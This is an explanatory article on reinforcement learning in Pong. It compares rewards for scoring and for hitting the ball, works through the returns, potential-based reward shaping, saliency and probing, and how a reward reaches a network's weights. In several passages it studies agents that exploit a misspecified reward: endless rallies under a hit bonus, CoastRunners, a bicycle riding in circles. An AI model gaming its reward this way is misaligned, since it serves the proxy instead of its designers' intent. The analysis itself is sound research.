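# How the choice of reward in simple games changes what an agent learns to attend to

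## Pong, reward and what it means for an agent to attend

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. The designer chooses a reward scheme, which sets which events earn a reward and how large each reward is. In many experiments, the scheme is the only information about the designer's purpose that is used in training. Two schemes can sound nearly the same in English and still reward different things.

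In the simple video game Pong, researchers can train one agent with rewards for winning points and another with rewards for hitting the ball. They can then ask whether the two agents play differently. A harder question is whether the agents' decisions come to depend on different objects on the screen.

### The game and its two rewards

Pong, first released in 1972, is a simplified version of table tennis. Each side has a paddle that slides up and down near its edge of the screen. The ball bounces off the paddles and the top and bottom walls. When it gets past a paddle, the other side scores, and the screen displays both scores. Most research uses the version for the Atari 2600 home console, in which the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left (Farama Foundation, *Pong*). The first side to reach 21 points wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. *Improving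 Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists six actions. These are three movements (stay, up, down), each with or without the button that starts play.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, and that the two heights have a correlation above 99%. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle as well as from the ball itself.

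In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used two rewards in a version of Pong they wrote for the study. The scoring reward, which is the game's own, is +1 when the ball passes the opponent and −1 when it passes the agent. The hitting reward is +1 each time the agent's paddle returns the ball and −1 when the agent misses it.

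| Event | Scoring reward | Hitting reward |
|---|---|---|
| The ball passes the opponent | +1 | 0 |
| The agent's paddle returns the ball | 0 | +1 |
| The ball passes the agent | −1 | −1 |

The penalty is the same in both columns, but different events earn a positive reward. If the agent returns the ball five times and then wins the point, the rally is worth 1 under the scoring reward and 5 under the hitting reward. If it misses after five returns, the totals are −1 and 4.

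### How an agent learns from a reward

At each time step during training, the agent receives an observation (in Pong, an image of the screen) and picks an action. The game then returns a reward, usually zero, and the next observation. The agent's policy, written π, is the learned rule it uses to choose an action from what it sees. Nobody tells the agent that the small moving square is a ball, or which of its last seventy movements won the point.

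That delay between a useful movement and its reward is the reason for training on more than the immediate reward. The quantity that the agent learns to increase is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that arrives in 15 steps counts as 0.86, and one that arrives in 17 steps counts as 0.84. Discounting favours rewards that come sooner and keeps the sum finite when play could go on forever. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that play stops at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 looks ahead about a hundred steps. An agent with γ = 0 would maximise only the immediate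 reward.

Suppose the agent hits the ball back at steps 10 and 50, the ball passes the opponent at step 70, and play ends there. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return from step 0 is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.49, under the scoring reward. For the same play, the hitting reward gives 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99⁵⁰, or about 1.51.

In practice the agent cannot know the return in advance, because it depends on what happens next. It can learn to estimate it. The value function gives the expected return from a situation $s$ if the agent keeps following its policy:

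$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The related quantity $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. Both quantities depend on the reward scheme. For example, a ball already out of the opponent's reach is worth nearly a full point under the scoring reward. Under the hitting reward, the agent earns nothing more from that ball, and any remaining value comes from later rallies.

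The agents in most of these experiments are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters across an image and records where each one responds. A single still image does not show which way the ball is moving, so researchers usually stack several consecutive frames into one input. Beylier and colleagues shrink each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stack four of them, which makes 28,224 numbers. These pass through three convolutional layers and then a layer of 512 units, and a final output layer turns the 512 activities into a choice of action. An agent's representation is the pattern of activity inside the network from which it chooses actions or predicts return. In this design, the 512-unit layer is the obvious place to look for that representation.

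Learning algorithms differ in what they train the network to output. DQN (deep Q-network), introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013), estimates the return of each possible action, normally takes the action with the highest estimate, and learns from random samples of stored past experience. Until DQN learned Atari games from pixels, games researchers widely thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate to be useful, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). A2C (advantage actor-critic), which goes back to *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic), and makes an action more likely when its result is better than the critic's estimate. PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017), is also an actor-critic method, but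 it removes the incentive to push an action's probability far from its old value in a single update.

In Beylier and colleagues' actor-critic networks, the actor and the critic share every layer up to and including the 512-unit layer. This matters for questions about attention because whatever appears in the shared layers may serve the choice of action, the prediction of return, or both.

### Four things that "attends to" can mean

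A Pong agent might use the ball only to tell when a shot is coming, and use the height of the opponent's paddle to decide where to wait. This works in ordinary play because the opponent's paddle is nearly always level with the ball, so the agent would look as if it were following the ball. The paddle's height is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about. Delfosse and colleagues and *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) both raise this possibility for their own trained agents. There are at least four ways to define what such an agent attends to, and they may give different answers.

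Researchers most often measure what an agent attends to with a saliency map, a picture that marks how much each part of the input influenced the network's output. Gradient methods make one by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Perturbation methods blur a small patch of the image and record how much the output, or the activity of an inner layer, changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing the credit at each layer among the units that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. Adding up the saliency on each object gives an attention profile, such as 40% for the ball and 25% for the opponent's paddle (figures invented for illustration).

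A good saliency map for the imagined agent would correctly mark both the ball and the opponent's paddle, since both affect the output. But most people would wrongly conclude from it that the agent tracks the ball and pays some attention to the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues make the general point that such maps show that an element is important but not why. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) go further in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They argue that the explanations people draw from saliency maps are often unfalsifiable, and that the maps are better treated as a source of hypotheses to test by changing the game.

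"Attention" is a technical term in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer divides its input into pieces, and its attention weights determine how much information each piece draws from each of the others. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) examines these weights in VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft. VPT's pieces are video frames, so a high weight picks out a moment in the agent's recent past, not an object on the screen. A paddle-watching agent built the same way might put a high weight on the latest frame, which contains the ball and both paddles, but the weight would not show which of them mattered. The convolutional networks in the Pong experiments described above have no attention weights, and "attention" in the papers on those experiments means saliency.

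Another approach skips the question of influence and asks what information the network contains. The tool is a linear probe, a very simple model that someone trains separately to predict a property of the game from the network's activity:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activity of a layer (for example, the 512 numbers), $\hat{y}$ is the predicted property, such as the height of the ball, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $g$ is a fixed function that puts the answer in the right form. If the probe predicts well, the information is present in an easily readable form. But a representation can hold information that no later computation uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the opposite problem in networks that count objects in images, where a part of the network can influence the output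 even though a probe finds little information there.

In Pong, a probe can seem to find information that the agent does not represent. Suppose the imagined agent represents the height of the opponent's paddle but not the height of the ball. A probe for the ball's height would still do extremely well, because the two heights are nearly the same in normal play. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a work on robot control, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if the probe succeeds on data like its training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still succeeds after someone changes the inputs on which the property depends. In Pong, this would mean editing the images so that the ball and the opponent's paddle are at different heights. The probe would then fail, because its output would match the paddle's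 height instead of the ball's. Even strong decodability does not establish whether the agent uses the information to choose its actions.

The last meaning is reliance. An agent relies on a feature if altering that feature changes its behaviour. For example, a researcher can move the opponent's paddle to the top of the screen while the ball flies towards the bottom. If the agent's paddle goes up, it relies on the opponent's paddle to set its own height, whatever the saliency map looked like. Researchers can run a similar test inside the network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures whether behaviour changes.

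Reliance is the meaning of "attend" that matters most for predicting what an agent will do in a new situation, but the tests for it have weaknesses too. If an agent can get the height from either the ball or the paddle, hiding either one alone may change nothing, and a careless experimenter would conclude that neither matters. The agent may also play badly simply because the altered screen is so unlike anything in training. Moving an object to a plausible new place is usually more informative than deleting it.

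### Why small games, and what the experiments can show

Pong is useful to researchers because they can control nearly everything in it. Software can label every object automatically, using the console's memory in the Atari version and the colours in Beylier and colleagues' version, and researchers need these labels to build an attention profile. Lu and colleagues, who study networks that learn to simulate the game, chose Pong because play depends on small objects and on exact contact between ball and paddle, which makes errors in a simulation easy to see.

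Changing the reward is just as easy. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) kept the penalty for losing a point at −1 and varied only the reward for scoring one, between −1 and +1. A fair comparison takes some care, because a new reward scheme can also make the training signal stronger or weaker overall. Tampuu and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to keep the sum of their absolute values equal across schemes.

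Agents can also be trained repeatedly, because training takes little computation. Two agents with the same reward and different random starting points can end up playing differently, so comparing one agent with one other is weak evidence. Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents for each variant of their game. They also kept the graphics similar across variants. Saliency maps are known to be affected by the size, colour and edges of objects as well as by what the network has learned, and similar graphics should keep that bias roughly the same across variants.

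Evidence about how reward affects attention comes in several forms, each with limits. Mathematical analysis can establish which policies earn the highest return under each reward and what a network must be able to distinguish to follow them, but not whether a real training run will find such a policy. Experiments that change only the reward and then count hits, misses and points can show that the reward caused a difference in play, although networks with very different inner workings could produce the same counts. Measuring saliency in the same experiment can show that the reward changed what influences the network's output, but not whether the agent relies on an object in the way the saliency map suggests.

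Altering the game or the network after training directly tests what an agent relies on, but on its own it doesn't show what caused that reliance. An agent might rely on the opponent's paddle because of the reward, but an opponent that follows the ball might produce the same habit under any reward. Testing whether the reward is the cause would require training many agents under each reward scheme and applying the same alteration to all of them.

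Case reports of games whose scores rewarded the wrong event are weaker evidence. They prove that a failure can happen and often explain how, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people write up striking failures and not uneventful runs. Work on driving agents and language models comes closer to the systems people care about, but researchers lose most of the control that Pong allows. Nobody can label everything in a street scene or a conversation, and few groups can afford to train a large model fifty times to see how much the results vary.

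## What theory says about behaviour: paying for points and paying for hits

An agent that returned every ball and never tried to win would do very well under the hitting reward and earn nothing under the scoring reward. Attacking is risky in Pong, so an agent rewarded for hits has a reason to play this way. Delfosse and colleagues note that the computer opponent easily returns a flat shot. To hit the ball steeply enough to beat it, the agent has to use the last three pixels at either end of its 16-pixel paddle. In *Modularization of End-to-End Learning*, Melnik, Schilling and colleagues (2019) built a program that records where the ball meets the paddle and what reward follows. Hits in the middle never led to a point for either side. Hits at the edge had the highest expected reward, but the agent lost the point when the ball passed just beyond the edge, so trying for the best shot risks missing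 the ball.

### One rally, worked through

Suppose that one exchange, from the agent's hit to its next hit, takes 42 time steps, and that the discount factor γ is 0.99. A reward that arrives one exchange later then counts for g = 0.99⁴² ≈ 0.656 of its face value. At each hit the agent chooses between two shots. A safe shot always comes back. An aggressive shot ends the point one exchange later, and the agent wins it with probability 0.6 and loses it with probability 0.4. Play stops when the point ends. (All these figures are invented for illustration.)

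Under the scoring reward, safe shots forever are worth 0, because nobody ever scores. An aggressive shot is worth

$$g\,(0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 1) = 0.2g \approx 0.131$$

The agent should attack at once, because playing safe shots first would only delay this gain, and each exchange of delay multiplies it by 0.656.

Under the hitting reward, an agent that always plays safe shots earns 1 now, g after one exchange, g² after two, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − g) ≈ 2.90. An aggressive shot earns 1 for the hit and then risks the penalty for a miss, so it is worth only 1 − 0.4g ≈ 0.74, and the agent should never attack. Even a shot certain to win would be worth only 1, because winning the point earns nothing and leaves no more balls to hit.

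Designers more often add a small payment for hits to the scoring reward than replace one with the other. Call this bonus b. Safe play is now worth b/(1 − g) and an aggressive shot b + 0.2g, so safe play is better when

$$\frac{b}{1-g} > b + 0.2g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{bg}{1-g} > 0.2g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b > 0.2\,(1-g) \approx 0.07$$

| Reward scheme | Safe shots forever | Aggressive shot now | Best play |
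|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring reward | 0 | 0.131 | Attack |
| Hitting reward | 2.90 | 0.74 | Rally forever |
| Scoring reward plus b per hit | 2.90b | b + 0.131 | Rally forever if b is above about 0.07 |

A bonus worth 7% of a point is therefore enough to turn an agent that tries to win into one that never tries. The change is abrupt in this example. The best agent attacks immediately when the bonus is 0.06 and rallies forever when it is 0.08.

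The threshold depends on how often the aggressive shot wins and on the discount factor γ. If the shot wins with probability p, the threshold is (2p − 1)(1 − g). This rises to 0.34 for a shot that always wins, so a bonus is less likely to divert a strong attacker. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the threshold to about 0.008, because the agent gives more weight to future hits.

Some of the simplifications matter little. A real agent sometimes misses after a safe shot, but if it lost 5% of safe exchanges, safe play would still be worth 2.56 under the hitting reward. The assumption that play stops with the point matters much more, because in a real game another serve follows. If the agent's next hit comes k exchanges later after an aggressive shot than after a safe one, the threshold becomes 0.2(1 − g)/(1 − gᵏ). With k = 1 it is 0.2, nearly three times as high. As k shrinks towards zero the threshold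 grows without limit, since an attacking agent would then hit the ball as often as a rallying one and lose no bonuses. The hitting reward therefore discourages attacking because the agent loses hitting time between points. Some training code for Pong does cut off the return at the end of every point, and the 0.07 threshold applies to agents trained that way.

The pure hitting reward still favours safe play when k = 1, by 2.90 to 1.29. Tampuu and colleagues trained agents that kept up long rallies, but they changed the reward in a different way.

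### A bonus that leaves the best play alone

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to speed up learning. In a result that most later work on the subject builds on, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do it without changing which policy is best. The designer picks a function Φ, called the potential, which gives every state of the game a number for how promising it looks. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives, on top of the normal reward,

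$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent thus gains when it reaches a more promising state and pays when it falls back. To see why this is harmless, add up the discounted extras over N steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. Every other potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way. The remaining term −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent started, so no action can change it. The other remaining term, from the last potential, shrinks to zero if play continues forever and Φ is bounded. In that case, every policy's return changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

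In a lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) presents a second proof, which compares single actions. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), so the action that was best stays best. Klassen adds that this shift holds for any policy, not only the best one, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

If play ends, the last term does not fade, and the agent can influence it by steering towards a particular ending. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the good ending is worth 100 + 10γ and the bad one 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the bad one whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state play stops fixes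 this. That includes an ordinary state where the training program reaches its time limit, as it will if the agent rallies forever.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, no other form of shaping is safe for every possible game, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A bonus of another form can still be safe in a particular game. In the rally above, a bonus of 0.05 per hit doesn't have the required form, but it leaves the best play unchanged because it is below the threshold. If the aggressive shot won 55% of the time instead of 60%, the threshold would be 0.034, and the same bonus would stop the agent from attacking. A designer who doesn't know the odds in advance can therefore rely only on the potential form.

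A flat bonus per hit does not have this form, because potential-based extras must add up to the same total from a given starting state whatever the agent does. The flat bonus adds up to 2.90b if the agent rallies forever but only b if it attacks. Giving the agent another 2.90b when the point ends, no matter who wins, would fix this by compensating it for the hits it can no longer make. Discounted by one exchange, this compensation brings the attacking total to 2.90b as well.

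The same repair applies to bonuses for staying in the game. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) added 0.1 to the reward at every time step of Pong because an agent that starts out playing at random rarely scores. With γ = 0.99, receiving 0.1 per step forever is worth 10, ten times as much as a point. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a constant bonus c per step is the same as a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), here −10. The bonus is harmless while play continues, but the potential has to return to zero at the end, so the final step should give 10 instead of 0.1. Otherwise, the agent has a reason to put off the end of the game.

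For Pong, a more natural potential is the distance between paddle and ball. Let d be the difference between their heights in pixels, and set Φ = −0.01d during play and 0 when play ends. The extra reward for a step on which the distance changes from d to d′ is then

$$F = 0.01\,(d - 0.99\,d')$$

If the paddle closes the gap from 20 pixels to 15, the agent earns 0.0515. If it then drifts back to 20, the agent loses 0.048. With the second step discounted, the round trip earns 0.004, the same as staying 20 pixels away for both steps. Bahrpeyma makes the general point that a loop can earn positive shaping reward, but the agent cannot do better by looping than by doing anything else.

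The condition on endings matters here too. If the designer forgot to reset the potential and the agent won a point with its paddle 80 pixels from the ball's height, the leftover potential would take away about 0.8 of that point.

Delfosse and colleagues tried a simpler reward based on the same distance. At every step, it gives the agent more reward the closer the paddle is to the ball, whereas the potential version rewards the agent for getting closer. Their reward therefore lacks the potential version's guarantee. Because a long rally gives the agent more time near the ball, it could in principle favour rallying in the same way as a hit bonus.

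Another way to keep a bonus from doing lasting harm is to shrink it to zero during training, as Behboudian and colleagues do in a method reviewed in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). The paper also reports their finding that a popular recipe for converting any bonus into potential form can still change the best policy, so the label "potential-based" doesn't guarantee that a method preserves that policy.

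### Rewarding the means as if it were the end

Hitting the ball is a means of winning points. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewarding a means as though it were valuable in itself can lead to the worst possible outcome, even though the agent learns to do useful things.

Marklund and colleagues' example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0 and can either stay or try to leave, which succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to the instrumental state, where each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent can either stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. They judge a policy by its average reward per step, with no discounting.

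With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. If a designer gives a reward of 5 for being in the instrumental state, as encouragement, the circuit earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. So the agent stays there, and by the original reward it earns −1 per step, the lowest average that any policy can get.

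Their main theorem is about rewards that mix the true reward r with V*, the value function of the best policy (measured here relative to the average reward). Apart from shifts and changes of scale, such a mixture has the form

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

where β, between 0 and 1, measures how far the scheme confuses being in a good position with getting a reward. However small β is, if it stays above some fixed level then a large enough M and a small enough ε make the resulting policy the worst possible one. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the problem carries over to environments with two properties: states with high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and states that are valuable as a means and easy to visit often, but whose own reward is well below average.

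Pong has the first property to some degree, because an agent cannot win points back to back. Each point needs a new serve and at least one more shot. The property holds far less strongly than in the three-state example, where the goal is out of reach for a hundred steps at a time. The number k from the rally calculation measures how strongly it holds. When the agent loses little hitting time by winning a point, a modest bonus does no harm.

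Pong only partly has the second property. A ball within reach of the paddle is valuable because it is a chance to win, and an agent that plays safe shots gets one every exchange. But its reward is 0, and whether 0 is "well below average" depends on how much the agent could earn by playing differently. In the worked example with k = 1, the attacking agent earns 0.2 for every two exchanges, so endless rallying loses only 0.1 per exchange. A strong agent would lose much more. The standard PPO agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained wins by an average of 20.9 points out of a possible 21, and its score would fall to 0 if it switched to endless rallies. That is still far above the −21 of an agent that misses everything. Pong therefore seems to meet the two conditions well enough for a hit bonus to produce an agent that rallies without scoring, but not the worst possible agent.

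Giving the agent a reward of V* for being in a state is the extreme case (β = 1) of the mistake that Marklund and colleagues describe. By the theorem of Ng and colleagues, it is safe to use V* as a potential instead, which rewards only changes in it. This also gives the agent about the best guidance possible. Müller and Kudenko note that every optimal action then receives a reward of exactly zero and every other action receives less, so the agent could in theory choose well by looking one step ahead.

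People can make this mistake without writing down a bonus. A common way to obtain a reward scheme is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. This method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. If they also consider what is likely to happen next, for example by preferring a clip of a paddle reaching the ball, the fitted function counts expected later reward as immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way, a reward function fitted to unlimited data on single steps equals V* plus a constant.

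The risk of loops is well known outside the theory. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a soccer robot whose accumulated reward for touching the ball outweighs the reward for scoring. The standard real cases are an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners and a simulated bicycle that rode in circles.

### Why designers pay for hits anyway

Designers add hit bonuses because an agent can take a very long time to find the best policy. None of the results above covers how long this takes.

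An agent starts out moving at random, and Delfosse and colleagues estimate that only about 3% of a random agent's attempts produce a winning shot. In their experiment the agent took about 2,230 steps on average to make one, and until then the scoring reward doesn't distinguish a good return from a bad one. With their reward for staying near the ball, the average fell to about 820 steps. Hits are also more common than winning shots. If the ball arrives at a random height, a 16-pixel paddle with 156 possible positions should hit it about one time in ten.

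Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, studied how much the choice of reward affects learning speed when the best policy stays the same. They drew about 10 million random reward schemes for a small grid world and kept the 5,000 or so that made the intended route optimal. They trained an agent on each using Q-learning, a simple relative of DQN that stores its estimates in a table. The agents differed widely in how quickly they settled on the route. Sowerby and colleagues also cite an older analysis of tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. If the agent is rewarded only at the goal, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a small penalty for every step, it grows roughly with the square of that number, because the agent starts to avoid what it has already tried.

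The action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, seems to matter. In the worked rally, attacking at once is worth 0.131 under the scoring reward and playing one safe shot before attacking is worth 0.086, a gap of 0.045. Under the hitting reward, the gap between safe and aggressive shots is 2.17, nearly fifty times as large. An agent whose estimates are still noisy could easily confuse the two shots under the scoring reward, and would have much less trouble under the hitting reward. The hitting reward is therefore easier to learn from, but an agent that is supposed to win learns the wrong behaviour from it.

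Frequent rewards do not always help. Sowerby and colleagues also trained agents to walk along a chain of 60 states. When every third state gave the same higher reward, the agents learned more slowly than without these rewards. Rewards that increased towards the goal sped up learning. A flat bonus for each hit seems closer to the equal rewards, since the tenth hit of a rally earns the same as the first whether or not the agent is any closer to winning. Nobody seems to have tested this comparison in Pong.

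Even the safe form of shaping can fail to help. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for table-based learners, adding a potential has the same effect as changing the starting estimates. Experience later corrects these estimates, but much of the potential's early effect depends on how it combines with the values already in the table. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, V* itself. The agent learned the route quickly when its initial estimates were all zero, but had not learned it after 100,000 steps when they were all 1 or all −1. They also show that a distance-like potential rewards some small moves in the wrong direction. With the Pong potential above, a paddle more than 99 pixels from the ball would earn a tiny positive reward for moving one pixel further away. This cannot change the best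 policy, but it can mislead an agent early in training.

Results from robotics are mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the safe form with ordinary bonuses on a humanoid robot and finds only marginal gains in learning speed, although the safe form was much less sensitive to the size of the bonus. *Robotic Table Tennis with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rewarded hitting the ball as well as returning it successfully, and the trained policy hit 99% of balls and successfully returned 89%. A hit bonus is much less dangerous when each episode has a single incoming ball, because the agent can't prolong a rally to collect more bonuses.

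Optimality results also give little information about the limits of the network, which may be too small to represent the best policy. Potential-based shaping still preserves the order of the policies the network can represent, since it shifts every return from a given start by the same amount. But training may reach a different one of those policies, because the network has to learn its estimates from the shaped rewards, which may be easier or harder to fit than the original ones. A flat bonus can change even the order. If a network is too crude to aim with the edge of its paddle, aggressive shots would lose it points, and rallying forever would be its best available play under the scoring reward as well.

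## What theory says about representation: how a reward reaches the network

The training program makes many small changes to a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units after it. The reward affects the network only through these changes; the network does not work out the best policy and then adopt it. Two reward schemes with the same best policy can therefore produce different representations.

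The reward usually goes to the training program and is not an input to the network. A Pong network takes in images and outputs action probabilities and a value estimate, so switching off the reward after training would not change how the agent plays. Atari Pong does display the score, so an image that includes the scoreboard contains some information about past points, but the screen shows no count of hits.

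### From the reward to the weights

In DQN, the reward enters through the prediction error, the gap between the return the network predicted and a better-informed estimate one step later:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

The program tries to shrink the square of this error, so each step changes the weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta Q(s_t, a_t)$$

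Here α is the learning rate, and the gradient ∇ lists how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly. In A2C and PPO, the corresponding step for the actor is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage $A_t$ is positive when an action turns out better than the critic estimated. Practical versions combine these estimation errors over several steps, but the reward is still one term in a single number that multiplies the gradient. The gradient depends on the image, the action and the current weights, so a reward of +1 carries no information about which object on the screen earned it.

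### One hit, traced through the network

Suppose the ball arrives just above the agent's paddle, and the policy gives a probability of 0.4 to moving up, 0.3 to staying and 0.3 to moving down. The agent moves up and returns the ball, which earns +1 under the hitting reward. The critic's estimate was 1.2 before the hit and is 0.7 after it, because the next hit is a whole exchange away. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) The advantage is then

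$$1 + 0.99 \times 0.7 - 1.2 \approx 0.49$$

The output layer gives each action a score, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. For the action taken, moving up, the gradient with respect to its score is 1 minus its probability, or 0.6. For each of the other two actions, it is minus the probability, or −0.3. Multiplying these gradients by the advantage gives +0.30 for moving up and −0.15 for each of the others. The next time the agent receives the same image, it is slightly more likely to move up.

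Each score is a weighted sum of the 512 activities in the layer below, and the weight from each unit changes in proportion to that unit's activity. For example, one unit might have an activity of 1.0 when the ball is above the agent's paddle, and another an activity of 0.8 when the opponent's paddle is higher than the agent's. With a learning rate of 0.01, their weights towards moving up grow by 0.003 and 0.0024. The opponent's paddle played no part in the hit, but its unit gets 80% as much credit as the ball's. Later steps would correct this if the ball and the opponent's paddle were often at different heights, but in Atari Pong they rarely are, so the agent can keep relying on the opponent's paddle.

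The step also changes what the units respond to. If the ball unit has a weight of +0.5 towards moving up and −0.5 towards moving down, the pushes on the two scores combine into a push of about +0.22 on the unit. The program then adjusts the convolutional filters below it so that the unit responds more strongly to similar images. A unit with no outgoing weights would get no push. The critic's prediction error also pushes on units in the layers that the actor and critic share.

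Earlier movements that brought the paddle into position get credit through the critic. Once the critic predicts a high return whenever the paddle is near an incoming ball, any movement that puts the paddle there has a positive advantage.

Under the scoring reward, the same hit earns 0. If the critic's estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the advantage is about 0.02, and the push is about twenty-five times weaker. A steep shot beyond the opponent's reach might raise the estimate from 0.10 to 0.80, for an advantage of 0.69. Units that respond to the point of contact or the opponent's position are likely to be active then, and they get much of the credit. Many PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch of experience. This makes their overall size similar across reward schemes, but the schemes still differ in which moments get the credit.

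### Which situations an agent has to tell apart

Bisimulation is a mathematical test of which situations an agent can treat as the same without losing anything. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a robot that washes dishes: new wallpaper in the kitchen changes nothing relevant to its task. The formal version, as *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) states it, sorts states into groups so that any two states s and s′ in the same group satisfy two conditions for every action a:

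$$r(s,a) = r(s',a)$$

$$p_a(s \to C) = p_a(s' \to C) \quad \text{whichever group } C \text{ is chosen}$$

Here $p_a(s \to C)$ is the probability that action a takes the game from state s to a state in group C. So every action must earn the same immediate reward in both states and must lead to each group with the same probability. One way to find the groups is to start with all states together, separate those with different rewards, then separate those that lead to different groups, and repeat until nothing changes. States that remain together have the same best achievable return for every action, as *DeepMDP* (2019) notes, so merging them doesn't lower the return the agent can achieve.

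Suppose the ball is flying towards the opponent in two Pong states that differ only in the height of the opponent's paddle. The opponent will reach the ball in one state and miss it in the other. Whether the agent has to tell the two states apart depends on what a miss leads to.

| What happens if the opponent misses | Scoring reward | Hitting reward |
|---|---|---|
| The rally ends and a new serve follows later | Paddle matters: a miss earns +1 | Paddle matters: a miss delays the next hit |
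| The ball bounces off a wall behind the opponent and comes back just as the paddle would have returned it | Paddle matters: a miss earns +1 | Paddle does not matter |
| The opponent never misses, and its paddle's height does not affect the return | Paddle does not matter | Paddle does not matter |

The second row is the only one in which the choice of reward determines whether the paddle is relevant. Ordinary Pong belongs in the first row, so this theory gives no reason to expect that an agent trained on hits can ignore the opponent.

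The position of the opponent's paddle matters about equally under both rewards. In the worked rally, endless safe play was worth 2.90 at each hit. If a miss delays the next hit by one exchange, this falls to 1.90. When the opponent misses, the hitting agent therefore loses the equivalent of one hit, while the scoring agent gains one point. Both agents have a reason to represent the opponent's paddle, but the scoring agent should aim away from it and the hitting agent should aim at it.

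What the network learns to represent also depends on how the agent plays. The Atari opponent easily returns flat shots, so an agent that plays only flat shots will seldom see it miss. In the situations that agent meets, the opponent's paddle makes almost no difference to the reward, so training puts little pressure on the network to represent the paddle, except as a proxy for the ball's height.

A trained network may represent less or more than bisimulation keeps. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes bisimulation as the strictest of the standard ways to merge states, and a policy can often work with fewer distinctions. For example, when the ball is out of reach behind the agent's paddle, its speed affects when the −1 arrives, but no action can prevent the −1, so the critic needs the speed but the actor does not. A network may also keep more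 than it needs, since ordinary DQN or PPO training has no penalty for representing the wallpaper.

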